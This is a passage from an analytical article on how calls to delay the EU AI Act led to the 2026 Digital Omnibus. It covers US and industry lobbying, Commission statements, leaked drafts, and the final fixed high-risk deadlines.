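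The late 2026 target therefore looked out of reach for most of the standards. The public enquiry on EN 18286 was due to open in autumn 2025, so that standard took roughly a year to get from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 for companies to be able to rely on it by the new legal deadline of 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk rules take effect.

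## How did calls for a delay become a change in the law?

The US administration, European companies and several EU governments pressed the Commission to delay the AI Act in the spring and summer of 2025. The Commission publicly refused in July, but in November it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to start.

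### The American request

On 26 April 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the code of practice in its current form. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter.

Three days later, Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*, described the American position from a detailed commentary that MLex had seen. Washington had sent a démarche, a formal diplomatic request, asking the Commission to pause the AI Act or at least to repair the code. It wanted five changes to the code:

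- more flexibility
- less prescriptive wording
- closer alignment with the AI Act
- stronger protection of trade secrets
- a clearer account of how the code relates to EU copyright law

The code's alignment with the law matters because the code is supposed to explain existing legal duties. If it went beyond the law, companies that signed it would take on extra obligations.

The code was due in May, but disagreement over its contents delayed it, according to IAPP. It came out in July, and the duties it explains took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, so the United States did not get the pause it wanted. This does not show whether any of the five points influenced the final wording.

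### A pause considered, then denied

On 26 May 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was considering a delay. He attributed this to the controversy over the code, growing resistance from industry and the late technical standards. The Commission might "stop the clock" on enforcement and use the time to pass targeted amendments.

The starting dates are written into the AI Act, so the Commission could not postpone them alone. The European Parliament and the Council both had to agree to amend the law.

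Some politicians were receptive to a delay. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 4 June, in *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*, that Aura Salla, a centre-right MEP, thought a short delay might help to "get our act together". She also warned that constant revisions would leave companies unsure what the law required. The next day, Poland raised the possibility of a pause at a meeting of EU ministers. IAPP reported that the Czech Republic wanted a pause of at least two years. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to reviewing the deadlines because the standards were late, according to the news service Table.Media. Governments had therefore already taken up the idea when Henna Virkkunen declined on 6 June to rule out postponing parts of the Act.

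Industry made its most visible appeal on 3 July. Nearly 50 heads of major European companies asked in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The signatories included the aircraft maker Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, was also lobbying. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, however, accused the Commission of putting fundamental rights at risk "in favour of Big Tech's corporate interests".

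The Commission answered on 4 July, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. This did not rule out a later change to the law, since Regnier was talking about deadlines already in it, the next of which was only four weeks away. Another spokesperson said of the planned digital omnibus that "all options remain open for consideration at this stage".

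### The autumn dispute

A planned "omnibus", a package that simplifies existing laws, gave supporters of a delay a practical way to pursue it. In October 2024, EU leaders had called for action on the problems identified in two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The Commission had been responding with omnibus packages since February 2025, and one on digital rules was due by the end of that year.

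In an interview, the two MEPs who were to lead Parliament's work on the AI amendments warned the Commission against hasty changes and asked for more centralised enforcement instead. Bertuzzi (2025) reported this on 22 September in *Leading EU lawmakers caution about upcoming AI Act amendments*.

On 8 October, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU digital laws overhaul must prioritize legal clarity, Dutch government warns*, reported that the Dutch government also wanted simpler implementation rather than later deadlines. The government's *Non-paper on reducing the regulatory burden of the digital rulebook* confirms this, preferring more clarity "above extending deadlines". The argument is reasonable, since a later deadline does not make it clearer to companies what the law requires. The Dutch also asked for simpler quality management rules for small and medium-sized companies. The deadlines were still extended,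 but the Dutch got much of what they asked for on quality management.

By then the Commission was leaning towards a delay. On 15 October, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out focus of AI law amendments to improve implementation* (2025) that the Commission, under pressure from industry over missing standards, might use the amendments to delay the high-risk duties by a year, to 2027.

Germany's digital ministry wanted to go further. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* that its draft paper called for a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller companies and broader exemptions for research. The draft also proposed abolishing the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires some users of high-risk systems to examine how a system could affect people's rights. The final law keeps the assessment but lets organisations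 refer to work they have already done under data protection law.

The German paper came from one ministry, but the federal government also supported easing the rules. At about the same time, it sent Brussels a ten-page list of changes it wanted in EU digital law, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. On the eve of the Commission's proposal, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reported that France and Germany backed the plan to ease AI and data rules.

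### What the leaked draft left out

The draft that Bertuzzi obtained on 6 November 2025 contained most of what the Commission proposed thirteen days later, but not the delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems. Neither Bertuzzi's summary of the draft nor his post that day mentions such a delay, and the law firm CMS lists none in its summary, *LEAKED* (2025). Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November that there would be no "stop-the-clock", or pause in deadlines, for the AI Act.

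PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025) seems to conflict with the other accounts. Citing the Financial Times, it described a one-year "grace period" for the most advanced models. The phrase may refer loosely to the draft's one-year grace period for labelling AI-generated content, which applied to generative AI already on the market.

The table compares the draft with the European Commission's formal proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and with the law Parliament and the Council adopted.

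| Subject | Draft, 6 November 2025 | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Law as adopted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | No delay | Start depends on standards or other support being ready; latest dates 2 December 2027 (listed areas) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Fixed at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Content labelling by generative AI already on the market | One-year grace period, with fines from 2 August 2027 | Grace period until 2 February 2027 | Grace period until 2 December 2026 |
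| AI literacy | No duty on companies | Responsibility moves towards the Commission and EU countries | Companies must support staff training but need not guarantee a level of knowledge |
| Smaller companies | Some reliefs extended to "small mid-caps", roughly 250 to 749 employees | Reliefs extended | Reliefs extended, including simpler documentation and a lower cap on fines |
| Central enforcement | AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models | AI Office strengthened | AI Office strengthened, with exceptions and procedural safeguards |

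The labelling row concerns machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, that let software recognise AI-generated content. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* noted that the November proposal already gave companies less time than the leaked draft, and lawmakers then cut the proposed six months to four. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately.

Bertuzzi correctly noted in his post that the draft imposed no AI literacy duty on companies. Faegre Drinker's *The European Union’s Digital Omnibus and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar shift of responsibility in the proposal. But lawmakers restored a weaker duty, so a company that cancelled its staff training in November would have acted too soon.

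Bertuzzi's October report was therefore a better guide to the most important change, the delay, than the draft he obtained in November. The Commission either decided on the delay late or kept it out of the draft circulating at the time.

### A date that could move

According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards, common specifications or guidelines, rather than simply delaying the rules by a year. Once the Commission confirmed that enough of this support was available, companies would have six months to comply if their systems were in an area listed in the Act, and twelve if the AI was part of a regulated product. For example, if the Commission had given that confirmation in January 2027, the rules for software that sorts job applications would have begun in July. If it had never given it, they would have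 begun on 2 December 2027.

The idea was to spare companies from having to comply before they had been told how. But companies would have had to plan around a decision the Commission had not yet taken. In *EU AI Act delays and changes open door to a long string*, a comment published on the day of the proposal, Bertuzzi (2025) criticised the proposal's "unclear deadlines", enforcement gaps and mismatched legal requirements. He also pointed out that lawmakers had little time, because the amendments had to pass before August.

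Lawmakers removed the uncertainty by setting fixed dates for the rules to start. In the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they say the Commission should have the necessary support ready "in due time". But the dates no longer depend on that support, so the rules could still start without a full set of standards.

### From proposal to law

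If the amendments had missed the August 2026 deadline, the original high-risk rules would have started to apply before most of the standards were finished. The EU institutions therefore separated the AI omnibus from the rest of the digital package and put it on a faster track, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). When the omnibus passed, they were still negotiating the package's changes to data protection and cybersecurity law.

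Enforcement took up much of the Council's attention. On 13 February 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes* that a new redraft consolidated the AI Office's powers but added procedural guarantees for companies. The redraft also clarified the office's investigative tools, the penalties and the role of the courts.

The adopted law takes a similar approach, making the AI Office responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, but national authorities still oversee a hiring tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in certain sensitive areas, including policing, border management and the courts.

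The AI Office may inspect a company's premises in the EU and copy its records. Before finding a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to see the file. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine. The safeguards that Bertuzzi reported in February therefore lasted beyond the negotiations.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. Bertuzzi had left MLex by then, so his reporting there covers the making of the omnibus but not the final deal or its approval. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June.

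The delay is sixteen months for systems in listed areas and twelve for AI in regulated products. It could last much longer for some systems, because the high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system first sold before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that, under the omnibus, one unit lawfully on the market in time is enough to cover later identical units. A manufacturer that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption probably helps less with software that changes often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they qualified for the exemption.

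Another change matches an early report by Bertuzzi, who wrote in a post of 27 October 2025 that the Commission was considering easier treatment for products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices and industrial machinery. The final law takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For medical devices and several other products, the Commission may lift AI Act requirements where existing law gives equal protection.

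While loosening the Act, lawmakers banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Was the report of May 2025 right?

The omnibus combined a postponement with targeted amendments, much as Bertuzzi had described in May 2025. Two of the three causes he gave also fit the later record. Lawmakers cited late standards as a reason for the delay, and the companies' demands are public.

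The Commission's denial in July does not show that Bertuzzi was wrong, because he had reported that officials were considering a pause, not that they had decided on one, and Regnier was describing the Commission's position on that day. Virkkunen's remark in June also suggests that the idea was under discussion.

However, the May story was unclear about one important date. Its summary mentioned postponing the AI Act's "entry into application" without specifying which parts. The next duties, those for general-purpose models, took effect on time. An AI developer that had stopped preparing because of the story would have broken the law within ten weeks.

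Officials may have dropped the idea of a delay in July and returned to it in the autumn, when the standards were further behind schedule, so the outcome also does not prove that the Commission had a continuous plan. The November draft did not delay the high-risk rules, which makes it doubtful that the matter was settled much earlier.

### Did American pressure cause the delay?

Several news reports linked the delay to American interests. Reuters wrote in the headline of *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) that the move came "after Big Tech pushback". PYMNTS described the plan in the context of fierce opposition from US technology companies and the Trump administration. The timing fits, since the US request came a month before Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was considering a pause.

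In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU instead blame late standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. They argue that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs too much. The problem was real and predated the American request. In September 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, CEN and CENELEC had already warned of significant delays.

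The content of the law also suggests that American pressure alone does not explain the delay. The US government had asked for a pause of the whole Act and for changes to the code for general-purpose models, a market American companies lead. The duties for those models went ahead, and the delay covers high-risk systems, for which European companies and the German, Polish and Czech governments had sought more time.

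But a delay was not inevitable, since the Dutch government knew the standards were late and still preferred guidance to new deadlines. Political pressure, some of it American, helps explain why the Commission chose to postpone. In his May summary, Bertuzzi named the dispute over the code and industry resistance alongside the standards, but did not single out Washington. His account is better than the official one, which leaves out the lobbying, and better than the claim that Europe simply gave in to the United States.
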